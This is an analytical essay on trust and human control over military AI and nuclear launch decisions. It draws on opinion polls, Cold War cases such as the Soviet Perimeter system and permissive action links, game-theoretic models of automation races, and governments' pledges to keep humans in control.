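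### Whether talk of responsibility restrains anyone

Critics can argue that talk of responsible AI exists mainly to make military AI acceptable, and some supporters of responsible AI come close to agreeing. Defense One warned that public distrust could hurt recruitment and shrink military budgets, and suggested that the Pentagon would need to acknowledge ethical concerns to win "more hearts and minds". On this view, ethics is useful because it builds support for military AI. The directive also makes the Pentagon's public affairs chief responsible for approving guidance on how to talk about autonomous weapons, although any large department would do the same.

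Assurances about human control may not persuade the public very well. In the drone experiment, a promise that officers would answer for unlawful killings made people no more willing to choose the autonomous drone. Professionals may be easier to reassure, since the officers in Lushenko's survey trusted a system more when they read that regulations governed it. Legislators, allies and engineers may react the same way, and their consent matters more to a weapons programme than most voters' consent does.

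The reply to the charge is that a public commitment gives outsiders a standard to hold officials to, even if the officials only wanted good publicity. The history of "appropriate levels of human judgment" partly supports this, although the phrase took 14 years to reach a draft law. The Pentagon introduced it in 2012, and critics complained for years that it had no clear meaning. In 2026 senators drafted a law that uses the department's own words and adds requirements for supervision, manual control and records. Officials can't easily object to a principle they have defended at the United Nations for a decade.

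Since 2023, the revised directive has also required officials who buy a weapon to document any decision that it doesn't need senior review. Scharre compares this to adding a box to tick, which forces someone to ask whether the weapon needs review. An inspector who later found that the weapon had an autonomous mode would know from the record which decision to examine.

How much a commitment restrains anyone seems to depend mostly on its wording. Suppose a journalist learns that an American drone kept attacking outside the area its commander had set. The directive requires such a weapon to stop or seek operator input, so the journalist can show that it violated the Pentagon's own standard. If the journalist instead learns that an officer approved 300 targets in an afternoon, at 20 seconds each, the Pentagon can reply that 20 seconds was appropriate in the circumstances.

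## Trust in the leaders who decide on force

A rule that requires only "appropriate" judgment protects people only as far as the officials who interpret it deserve trust. That protection also depends on whether the leaders above them deserve trust, since they decide whether to fight and how much to leave to machines. Citizens have to trust these leaders. The leaders have to trust their officers to carry out orders faithfully and competently, and to trust their own judgment, sometimes with only minutes to decide. A leader may have one of these kinds of trust and lack another, as when a popular president fears a coup or a ruler with a loyal army panics at a false alarm.

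### One president and the nuclear arsenal

American presidents gained sole authority over nuclear weapons because President Truman wanted to restrain the military. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, commanders planned to use a third atomic bomb on 19 August 1945. When Truman found out, he told them not to use another without his explicit approval. His order gave a civilian control over the bomb, but no one else has to approve the president's decision to use it. Officers check a code to confirm that a launch order comes from the president, and the defense secretary has no veto.

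In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The launch codes confirm who gave an order, but not that person's state of mind. The Air Force took Hering off the course and later discharged him.

*Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* (El Baz) reports that 61% of Americans were uneasy about the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons in a 2023 poll, during Joe Biden's presidency. Distrust of Donald Trump has since given them another reason for unease. *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 59% of adults had little or no trust in Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, and 56% had little or no trust in him to make the right decisions about using force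 abroad. The full results (AP-NORC, 2026) show that 47% did not trust him at all on nuclear weapons.

These answers depend heavily on party. On nuclear weapons, 92% of Democrats had little or no trust in Trump, compared with 20% of Republicans. A Democratic president would probably get roughly the reverse, so the figures are a poor guide to how any president would behave in a crisis. Low trust also didn't prevent the war with Iran, which began five days after the interviews ended on 23 February.

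People who dislike sole authority do not necessarily want a second person to share it. In a 2025 UMass Amherst survey of 1,500 Americans, 56% of the general public wanted much stricter conditions for a nuclear launch, but only about a third of those, or one in five overall, wanted another authority besides the president. Others may have preferred limits on when to launch or what to hit, but a president could break these unless somebody had the power to refuse.

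People with military training gave similar answers. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* describes a survey of 750 veterans and serving personnel in June 2025, while Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Only 32% thought the president should keep unilateral authority, and support for it fell by 10 points as the crisis unfolded. If the researchers divided the respondents into three phases of equal size, that fall is about as large as the sampling error. The answer options also mixed two issues, because "limited and extreme circumstances" (47%) describes when to launch and not who decides, so a respondent could want both sole authority and great restraint.

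Most Americans also want presidents to share decisions about conventional war. The Institute for Global Affairs' *The New View on American Defense* found that 61% wanted presidents to need Congress's consent before starting military action overseas.

### Whom people want in charge of military AI

The public wants the government to control AI but doubts that it will do a good job. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in an October poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In a Fox News poll, only 11% of voters wanted the president to regulate AI, while about a quarter each chose the industry itself, the states and Congress.

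Those polls were about AI in general. On weapons, 73% of respondents in a March poll (ARI, 2026) wanted military policy to require a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system kills a target. In the same poll, 61% had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it. Surveillance is a different power, but the same government would enforce the rule about human operators.

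Some people seem to want companies to restrain the government. In February, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to keep their technology out of uses such as autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies must give the military full access, according to ITIF (2026). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that in March more voters supported such limits than opposed them, and nearly half sided with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Hegseth.

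This is weak evidence that people trust the companies, because few people in the same February survey named AI companies when asked whom they trusted on AI. Many respondents probably wanted any available check on a government they distrusted, as one would expect from people who trust neither leaders nor machines.

### Whether distrust of politicians makes people want algorithms

In civilian politics, a quarter of 2,500 Europeans surveyed would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Two years later, 51% of Europeans and about 75% of Chinese respondents liked the idea of giving some parliamentary seats to an AI, while 60% of Americans opposed it, NBC Washington reported. In a more recent study of 1,052 people in 68 countries, nearly 38% thought AI could make better decisions for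 them than government representatives, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*.

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey in Britain and Japan in which people who distrusted politicians were, if anything, less supportive of AI. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5.

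| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for AI that helps members of parliament decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Average support for AI or robots that decide instead of politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| Link between trust in government and support for AI that helps | positive | positive |
| Link between trust in government and support for AI that decides | none found | positive |

The links are modest. With age, sex, education and several attitudes held equal, a Briton who trusted the government completely would rate AI that helps about 0.6 points higher than one who did not trust the government at all. A plausible reason is that people expect the government to choose and run the AI, so those who distrust the government distrust the AI too.

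*Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), an American experiment, found that distrust can instead increase support for AI when people dislike a particular decision-maker. About 2,500 people said whether they would support AI setting the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, and Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link Powell to either party. Support for AI was higher among people who read that a president from the opposing party had appointed Powell. Among those whose belief about which party Powell was linked to changed, the estimated increase was more than 45%.

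The two studies are compatible. Pickering and colleagues measured trust in government generally, while the American experiment changed what people believed about one official. Someone may think software would be fairer than an opponent's appointee and still not want the government to use more of it.

Both studies concern civilian decisions, and I would not expect the American result to carry over easily to war.

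A central bank gets new figures on prices and jobs every month and can adjust its policy, whereas a leader deciding on war has few comparable cases to learn from and may be unable to correct a mistake. The Fed also has some independence from the president. Targeting software would belong to the president's armed forces, so a voter who distrusts the president would gain little from letting the software decide.

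American polls from the last week of February 2026 support this doubt. Nearly all Democrats distrusted Trump's decisions about force, and most Republicans did not. If distrust of a leader made people want machines to decide, Democrats should have been more willing than Republicans to let them. Yet Morning Consult found Democrats and Republicans equally likely to say that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. Democrats may have pictured that human as an officer rather than Trump, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

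Politicians can also use public distrust for their own purposes. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister appointed a chatbot called Diella as minister for public procurement, presenting it as an answer to corruption. Jasperse (2025), in *Albania is Showing the Perils of Outsourcing Democracy to Algorithms*, objects to treating a chatbot as the solution. The prime minister himself stayed in office. A leader could similarly present targeting software as a remedy for biased or brutal officers while still choosing who builds it and what it may attack.

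### Weapons that must always work and never go off

Leaders can't fire their weapons themselves, so they depend on people they may never have met. In his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, Peter Feaver called the resulting problem the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and must never go off otherwise. Measures that help with one requirement often make the other harder to meet.

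Suppose an officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without an order over some period, and a 5% chance of failing to carry out a real one. Adding a second officer can reduce either risk, but it increases the other.

| Who can launch | Launch without an order | Failure to launch when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Two officers who must both act | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10% |
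| Two officers, either of whom can act | about 1 in 500 | 0.25% |

The figures assume that the officers decide independently, but two people in the same bunker looking at the same false alarm would not.

Real officers may be less obedient than these. When UMass Amherst asked its military-trained respondents to imagine an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city, 44% said they would comply and 42% said they would refuse. Some of the others said it would depend on whether they trusted the president's motives. Saying you would refuse is much easier in a survey than when given a real order, but a leader who believed these figures would have reason to worry that such orders would not always be carried out, while a citizen might find that reassuring.

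Leaders also depend on officers for honest advice about machines. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust, because military leaders present AI as decisive. A president who asks these officers whether to buy a system may hear their support but not their doubts.

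### Locks, and orders given in advance

In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. Two years later President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons there. They keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, and later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

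A code lock on a nuclear bomb lets a leader worry less about the loyalty of whoever holds the bomb. The lock is a machine that keeps the decision to use the bomb with a human, but moves it from the pilot to the president. It also makes it harder to ensure that the bomb can always be used when the president orders it, because the code may not arrive if an attack destroys the headquarters that holds it. For this reason the US Navy long resisted such locks on its submarines. Britain went without them, and into the 1990s the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock.

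A leader who relies on a lock must also trust whoever manages the codes. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code for its missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, officers who cared most that the missiles would always launch when ordered had quietly disabled a safeguard that their civilian superiors believed was working.

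President Eisenhower placed more trust in commanders to reduce the risk that nuclear weapons could not be used when needed. In 1957 he authorised certain senior commanders to use them if an attack left no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. The commanders received detailed instructions by the end of 1959. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if communications failed. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, nevertheless kept versions of the arrangement.

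Advance delegation to a commander resembles a formal transfer of the decision to a machine, since in both cases the leader sets conditions beforehand and someone or something else acts on them. But a commander can notice that the conditions don't fit the situation, for example because the "attack" is an exercise tape. A machine follows its conditions more exactly, which is an advantage only if the leader foresaw every case.

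### Rulers who doubt their own officers

Hill and Gerras expect authoritarian rulers to automate because they fear their armies. Feaver's work supports part of this reasoning. He expected governments with poor relations with their armed forces to keep tight central control over nuclear weapons, but thought fear of a sudden attack would push them to delegate. Automation seems to offer both tight control and speed, because the ruler sets the rules and does not have to trust any officer with the launch.

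Some rulers weaken their own armies to protect themselves from coups. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge shows how they promote officers for loyalty, restrict realistic training and insist on approving small decisions. Saddam Hussein's Iraq fought better late in its war with Iran, after he loosened these restrictions for some units. A ruler who could get competent fighting from machines might never need to loosen them.

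China is the case that matters most. Its leaders have doubted both the skill and the loyalty of their officers:

- Chinese military media have complained for about a decade of the "five incapables". Some commanders, they say, can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.
- In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. A court martial sentenced him to five years in prison, and other officers carried out the order.
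- Xi Jinping replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, in 2023. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of another vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia.

Software that plans operations could make up for weak commanders, and an armed drone would have carried out the order that General Xu refused. This is good evidence that China's leaders have a motive to use such systems, but it doesn't show that they have acted on it. China is also adopting military AI for the same reasons as the United States, including speed and fear of falling behind, and these would apply even if Xi trusted every general.

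The counter-argument is that a ruler who distrusts his officers is unlikely to trust a machine, which is harder to monitor. The Chinese Communist Party supervises officers through political commissars, party committees and informers, none of which can tell whether a neural network will behave as promised. The ruler would have to rely on the engineers who train the system, the technicians who update it and the officers who supply its data. He would then depend on the loyalty of a few hundred specialists instead of thousands of officers, and each specialist might do more damage. Iran had a similar problem with Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, which wrecked centrifuges at a uranium plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

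Chinese experts share some of these doubts. Sam Bresnick's 2024 study for Georgetown University, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles and found that many authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems they couldn't trust. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* notes that China has also told other governments that humans must remain responsible for military AI. That statement is easy to make, but it suits a ruling party that wants no rival source of command.

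Fearful officers would also make the software worse. If they hide broken equipment and failed exercises from their superiors, the software will learn from the same false reports. A distrustful ruler will most likely automate lower-level tasks, and perhaps the surveillance of officers, while keeping the largest decisions for himself.

### Perimeter and the fear of deciding too late

A leader with loyal officers may still doubt his own ability to decide in time. Missiles from a submarine near the coast can arrive in about ten minutes, and some of that time passes before the warning reaches the leader. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". A leader who waits for certainty may die before giving an order, but launching on a warning could start a nuclear war because of a faulty chip.

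The Soviet Union built a partly automatic answer called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. It tested the system in November 1984 and put it into service early the next year. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed people involved in it for *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes roughly these steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership could activate the system, which gave permission in advance for a retaliatory strike.
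2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, radiation and shaking of the ground.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If there had been explosions and the leadership was silent, the decision passed to a small crew of duty officers in a deep, protected bunker.
5. If they went ahead, special rockets would take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

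Soviet planners had considered a version of Perimeter with no humans after the first step, and rejected it. The system kept humans at the first and last steps, but the crew's main power at the last step was to do nothing, and it's hard to call that meaningful control. They would already have had permission and a checklist whose conditions were met, and they would have been cut off from everyone who could tell them what had happened.

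Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the command system, argued that Perimeter made war by mistake less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning would not have to trust his own judgment of a radar screen. He could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leadership died.

Simple arithmetic shows why this could work. Let L be the harm a leader expects from launching on a false alarm, and R the harm they expect from waiting during a real attack and losing the ability to retaliate. If q is the probability that the alarm is real, launching looks better only when q is greater than L / (L + R).

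| How the leader sees losing the ability to retaliate | Launching looks better if the alarm is at least this likely to be real |
|---|---|
| Ten times as bad as a mistaken launch | 9% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| A tenth as bad | 91% |

Perimeter reduced R, because waiting no longer meant losing the ability to retaliate. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 before the sensor from the earlier example raised its alarm, the alarm would have a 50% chance of being real. A leader in the top row would launch, and one in the bottom row would wait.

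The reasoning is sound, but most of the evidence that Perimeter worked this way comes from people who helped build or run such systems. There is no public record of a Soviet leader switching it on during a crisis and deciding to wait. The system was also risky because a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure could look like a successful attack. A leader who felt safe from a surprise strike might also have taken more risks during a crisis.

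The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could only reassure Soviet leaders, not deter an American president who had never heard of it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system still existed.

Perimeter is a serious counterexample to the idea that transferring any decision to a machine weakens human control. It delegated a decision that leaders could not make if they were dead, which may have given them more time to decide while they were still alive. A system that recommended a launch on warning would instead add to the pressure on leaders to act at once, because its recommendation would seem authoritative.

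### Whether leaders can blame the machine

A leader who follows such advice may also hope to escape blame for the result. Filler calls AI a possible "moral car wash" because it lets leaders experience violence as authorised by technology rather than chosen by them. If a system predicts an attack with high confidence, a leader may feel compelled to strike first. The machine then becomes a "synthetic scapegoat", even though the leader has the same authority as before.

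Experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the public would excuse a leader for following an algorithm's recommendation. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) told Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions, an algorithm had recommended probation. People put some of the blame on the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less. In the first two samples, they blamed the judge slightly more when he had followed the algorithm than when he had decided alone, and in a third sample there was no significant difference. Some evidence suggested that people blamed the judge more if they thought he had given up his own judgment.

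Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, however, found in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to machines than by delegating to other people. The results may differ because Ozer and colleagues' judge received advice and still made the decision, while Feier and colleagues' decision-makers handed the task over. If the same holds in war, a leader gets little protection from blame by using a decision-support system and more by using an autonomous weapon. Consistent with this, Zwald and colleagues found that people blame a drone's operator less when the drone has more autonomy. None of these experiments involved a head of government, who can also keep the machine's advice secret or publish only the parts that help.

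Filler argues that responsibility follows authority. The US Navy holds a captain responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she was responsible for the crew and its training. By the same reasoning, a commander who authorises an autonomous system is responsible for what it does. Filler also separates traceability from accountability. A log can show how a system reached its output, and may do so better than a tired officer's memory, but somebody still has to answer for the decision to use the system.

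In practice, this would require that before a system is used, the commander knows when it is reliable and when it isn't, and that there is a record of its tests, its limits and who accepted each risk. Filler holds developers responsible for foreseeable flaws, operators for judgment in context, commanders for authorising use, and states for the rules. This division is reasonable, but unless the parties agree on it in advance, each can blame another after a disaster, as the competing explanations of the Minab strike suggest.

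Filler places control mostly before the fight, in testing, legal limits and the decision to activate a system, because people may be unable to intervene once the fighting starts. This approach suits missile defence better than target lists. When officers have time to examine each name on a list, the careful rules a leader set in advance don't justify excusing them from doing so.

Someone must also be able to enforce responsibility. The Navy can relieve a captain, but only voters, Congress and the courts can do much to hold a president to account. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who appears with Lushenko and colleagues, observes that machines will never stand trial for war crimes or explain to grieving relatives why a son died. A president can be tried and can answer to relatives, but may never be made to do either.

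### The lawsuit against launch on warning

In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger over "launch on warning", which Johnson defined as any set of procedures for firing nuclear missiles in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed an attack. He wanted a judge to declare it unconstitutional in peacetime.

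According to the transcript of the Ninth Circuit appeal hearing, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, made two main arguments against launch on warning. The first was that it took away Congress's power to declare war, since missiles would be in the air before Congress could meet. The second was that it delegated the president's power to wage war to a computer and so removed the president's discretion. When a judge asked whether Congress could cure these defects by approving the policy, she answered that it could cure only the first, so on her theory even a unanimous Congress could not let a computer exercise the president's judgment.

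John Penrose, for the government, didn't defend the policy. He said the issue was whether a court should rule on launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He argued that military and diplomatic affairs belonged to the president and Congress, and that judges had no workable standard for ruling on them. He added that Congress had approved any such capability by paying for it. One judge replied that appropriating money does not amount to approval.

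The judges were interested in the delegation argument. One restated it as a claim that installing the system was itself the decision to fight, because war could then begin without any human deciding on it. Another thought the ability to respond quickly might deter an attack, and pointed out that every machine makes mistakes. Johnson's case also had a factual weakness. He objected to a computer making the decision, but the government could reply that a president would still give the order, however few minutes the warning left.

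The court never settled whether a president may delegate the decision. The trial judge dismissed the case as a political matter. Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 for a different reason, which was that there was no evidence the government had officially adopted launch on warning. Johnson had relied on public knowledge and had not asked officers to testify about their orders. Anyone who brought a similar case against a secret military AI system would face the same obstacle, because the people who could prove that a machine was making the decision would usually break the law by saying so.

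## Trust between rival governments, and agreements to keep humans in control

A government that wants to know whether a rival's machines decide on attacks has even less evidence than Clifford Johnson had in his lawsuit. It can't question the rival's officers under oath, and the rival may publish statements to mislead it. It still has to form a belief, because that belief affects how many decisions it hands over to its own machines.

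### Why each state's choice depends on the other's

In a 1978 article on the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states that both want peace can end up in an arms race. Whatever makes one state safer tends to make its neighbour less safe, and the neighbour can't be sure that the first state won't use it to attack.

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to keep humans in control of attacks or automate them. The first number in each pair shows how good the outcome is for A, and the second how good it is for B.

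| | B keeps humans in control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans in control** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A automates** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do best if both keep humans in control. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will do so. Keeping humans is then worth 3p to A on average, and automating is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Keeping humans is better only if 3p is more than 1 + p, so p must be more than one half. If A puts the chance at 40%, it expects 1.2 from keeping humans and 1.4 from automating, so it will automate even though it would prefer that neither state did.

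This result depends on what a state gains by automating alone. The table shows how the required belief changes if that gain is larger than 2 and the other numbers stay the same.

| Value of automating alone | A keeps humans only if it thinks B will, with a probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 2.9 | 91% |
| More than 3 | No probability is high enough |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by automating, whether or not the other does. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, used that term for the governments' situation in February 2026, according to Reuters. If he was right, trust can't solve the problem, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still automate unless it faced a penalty for doing so.

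Rival states probably face a different strategic game depending on which decision they might automate. A machine that launches nuclear weapons could destroy the country that built it, so a state gains little by automating that decision when its rival does not. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, sees a consensus among nuclear powers that the danger of an accident outweighs any benefit. The temptation to automate alone is much stronger for target selection in a conventional war, where doing so might win battles.

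A state can also reduce the trust it needs by making itself harder to hurt. If keeping humans in control while B automates were worth 0.5 to A instead of 0, A would need to see only a one-in-three chance that B would show restraint. Submarines that can survive a surprise attack do something similar for a nuclear power, because its leaders can take longer to decide even if the enemy's machines are fast.

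Beliefs about a rival also shape how a government reads new evidence. Johnson quotes Jervis's observation that someone who thinks the other side is hostile "will see ambiguous information as confirming this image". Software doesn't necessarily correct this bias. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and its biased estimates contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

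In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd treats trust as a belief that the other state prefers to return cooperation rather than exploit it. Nicholas Wheeler thinks this leaves out the leaders themselves. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), he argues that a suspicious leader can dismiss almost any concession as a trick, and that leaders such as Reagan and Gorbachev overcame such suspicion partly by meeting and coming to trust each other as people.

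Wheeler's account applies better to a leader's intentions than to what happens in a headquarters. An American president might rightly believe that China's leader wants humans to decide, but that leader might not know if his own officers were approving targets after only a glance.

### What a pledge changes

Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is sincere about keeping humans in control, and B publicly promises to do so. If an insincere state would make the same promise, A has learned nothing:

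P(sincere, given the promise) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4

Now suppose B accepts something more demanding, such as inspections, which every sincere state but only half of insincere states would accept:

P(sincere, given the costly pledge) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57

This takes A past one half, so A will now keep humans in control. The pledge would have been enough even if two-thirds of insincere states had been willing to make it.

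Economists and political scientists call such an act a costly signal. It is credible because an insincere party would lose more by it than a sincere one would, enough to deter imitation. Spending a billion dollars on a centre for responsible military AI would not show that a government was sincere, since a state that planned to automate could build the centre too. Kydd's main examples come from the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, including tank divisions in Eastern Europe. A state planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those divisions, while one that wanted only to defend itself could spare them.

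A state could build drones that physically can't fire without a signal from a crewed station. This would restrict a state that plans to do without crews much more than one that intends to use them anyway. But an enemy could stop either state's drones from firing by jamming the signal. Jamming is a major reason both sides in Ukraine want drones that can finish an attack alone.

Demanding burdensome pledges can backfire if sincere states have other reasons to refuse them. Suppose a fifth of sincere states would reject inspections because they want to protect military secrets. Acceptance would raise A's belief only to about 0.52, and refusal would lower it to 0.21, so an honest but secretive government would look much worse than if nobody had asked.

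The calculation also assumes that a sincere B will keep humans in control whatever it thinks of A, but even a sincere B may automate out of fear. If A thinks there is a 57% chance that B is sincere, and an 80% chance that a sincere B trusts A enough to hold back, the chance that B keeps humans in control is only about 46%, and A automates after all. Each government therefore usually has to reassure the other.

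### Machines that make threats believable

Some strategists have argued that a state may gain by publicly giving up human control. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so a sane opponent will swerve and lose. A machine that retaliates automatically makes a government's threat more believable in much the same way, by removing the option to back down.

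The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that, once its owner switches it on, has some chance each day of starting a war. Nobody can stop it until the enemy gives in. If the daily chance were 1 in 100, the chance of war within a month would be 26%. Johnson explains Schelling's more general reasoning that the more automatic a response is, the less reason an enemy has to test the other side's nerve.

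Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people believe such threats. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the basic version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles there. Respondents then read a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear response. Some read that Russia's AI would launch nuclear weapons automatically if its sensors detected a NATO attack, and others read that humans would carry out the threat.

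In a September 2023 survey of 800 members of the public, 35% thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by a further 12 points. It also nearly doubled the share who strongly opposed defying Putin, from 10.9% to 20%. With automation, people also thought accidental nuclear use was 13 points more likely.

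The wording for this first group may have exaggerated the difference, since it stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. When the researchers removed that sentence and surveyed about 1,060 more people, respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy Putin.

They also put the softer version to 117 members of parliament in October 2024.

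| Average answer from members of parliament | Vague threat | Explicit threat, human launch | Explicit threat, automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by accident | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians did not find the automatic threat significantly more believable than the human one, but they were about 9 points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the automatic threat either made the politicians less certain of their own estimates, because nobody can bargain with a machine, or gave them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but with so few respondents the true effect could be much smaller than 9 points.

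A threat can make the enemy less likely to defy it and still raise the risk of war. Suppose an ordinary threat leaves a 10% chance that the enemy defies it, and the leader then has a 40% chance of launching, roughly what these politicians expected of Putin. The risk of nuclear war is 4%. A machine launches every time it is defied, so it would have to cut the chance of defiance from 10% to below 4% to lower that risk, even before counting false alarms. Nothing in the experiment suggests so large an effect, and on average the politicians still leaned toward defying Russia.

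Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis nobody could be so sure, because governments can't see their rivals' software. A ruler could announce an automatic system and secretly keep a way to cancel it, or announce human control and secretly automate.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems, but their results are a reason to worry about governments that have no interest in restraint. A ruler who cares more about winning a confrontation than about avoiding accidents might find an automatic threat attractive. Explicit nuclear threats also made the British public more supportive of military spending and less willing to disarm than a vague threat did, so the ruler would gain only a brief advantage and then face a better-armed rival.

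### What governments have put in words

Governments have made several statements about human control, and small differences in wording change what they require.

| Statement | Words about humans | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Shared policy |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | use "within a responsible human chain of command and control" | Voluntary |
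| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders' statement |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons | Voluntary |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | humans "should always be involved" | An American official's spoken account |

The Biden and Xi wording comes from the White House's account of their meeting in Lima. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who had six minutes to accept a machine's recommendation would still satisfy it. The 2022 wording is stricter because it also covers actions that inform the decision, presumably including warnings of an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States as having made commitments to limit automation in nuclear command. They do not list Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

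Neither text includes a way to check compliance, so an insincere state could have signed as easily as a sincere one. The Lima statement may still have been worth making, because when two states already believe that neither wants a machine to launch its missiles, a public statement makes it a little harder for either state's generals to propose such a machine.

The understanding between Trump and Xi is broader but much weaker in form. On 20 November 2026, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the major achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any of the written statements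 released after the talks.

Without a text, people disagree about what the presidents agreed to. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bessent as referring to "any" military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an agreement about major decisions and adds that neither government has explained how it will work. Bessent also referred to "SI", short for superintelligence. Reporters took this to mean AI in general, but the literal meaning might exclude the targeting software that armies already use.

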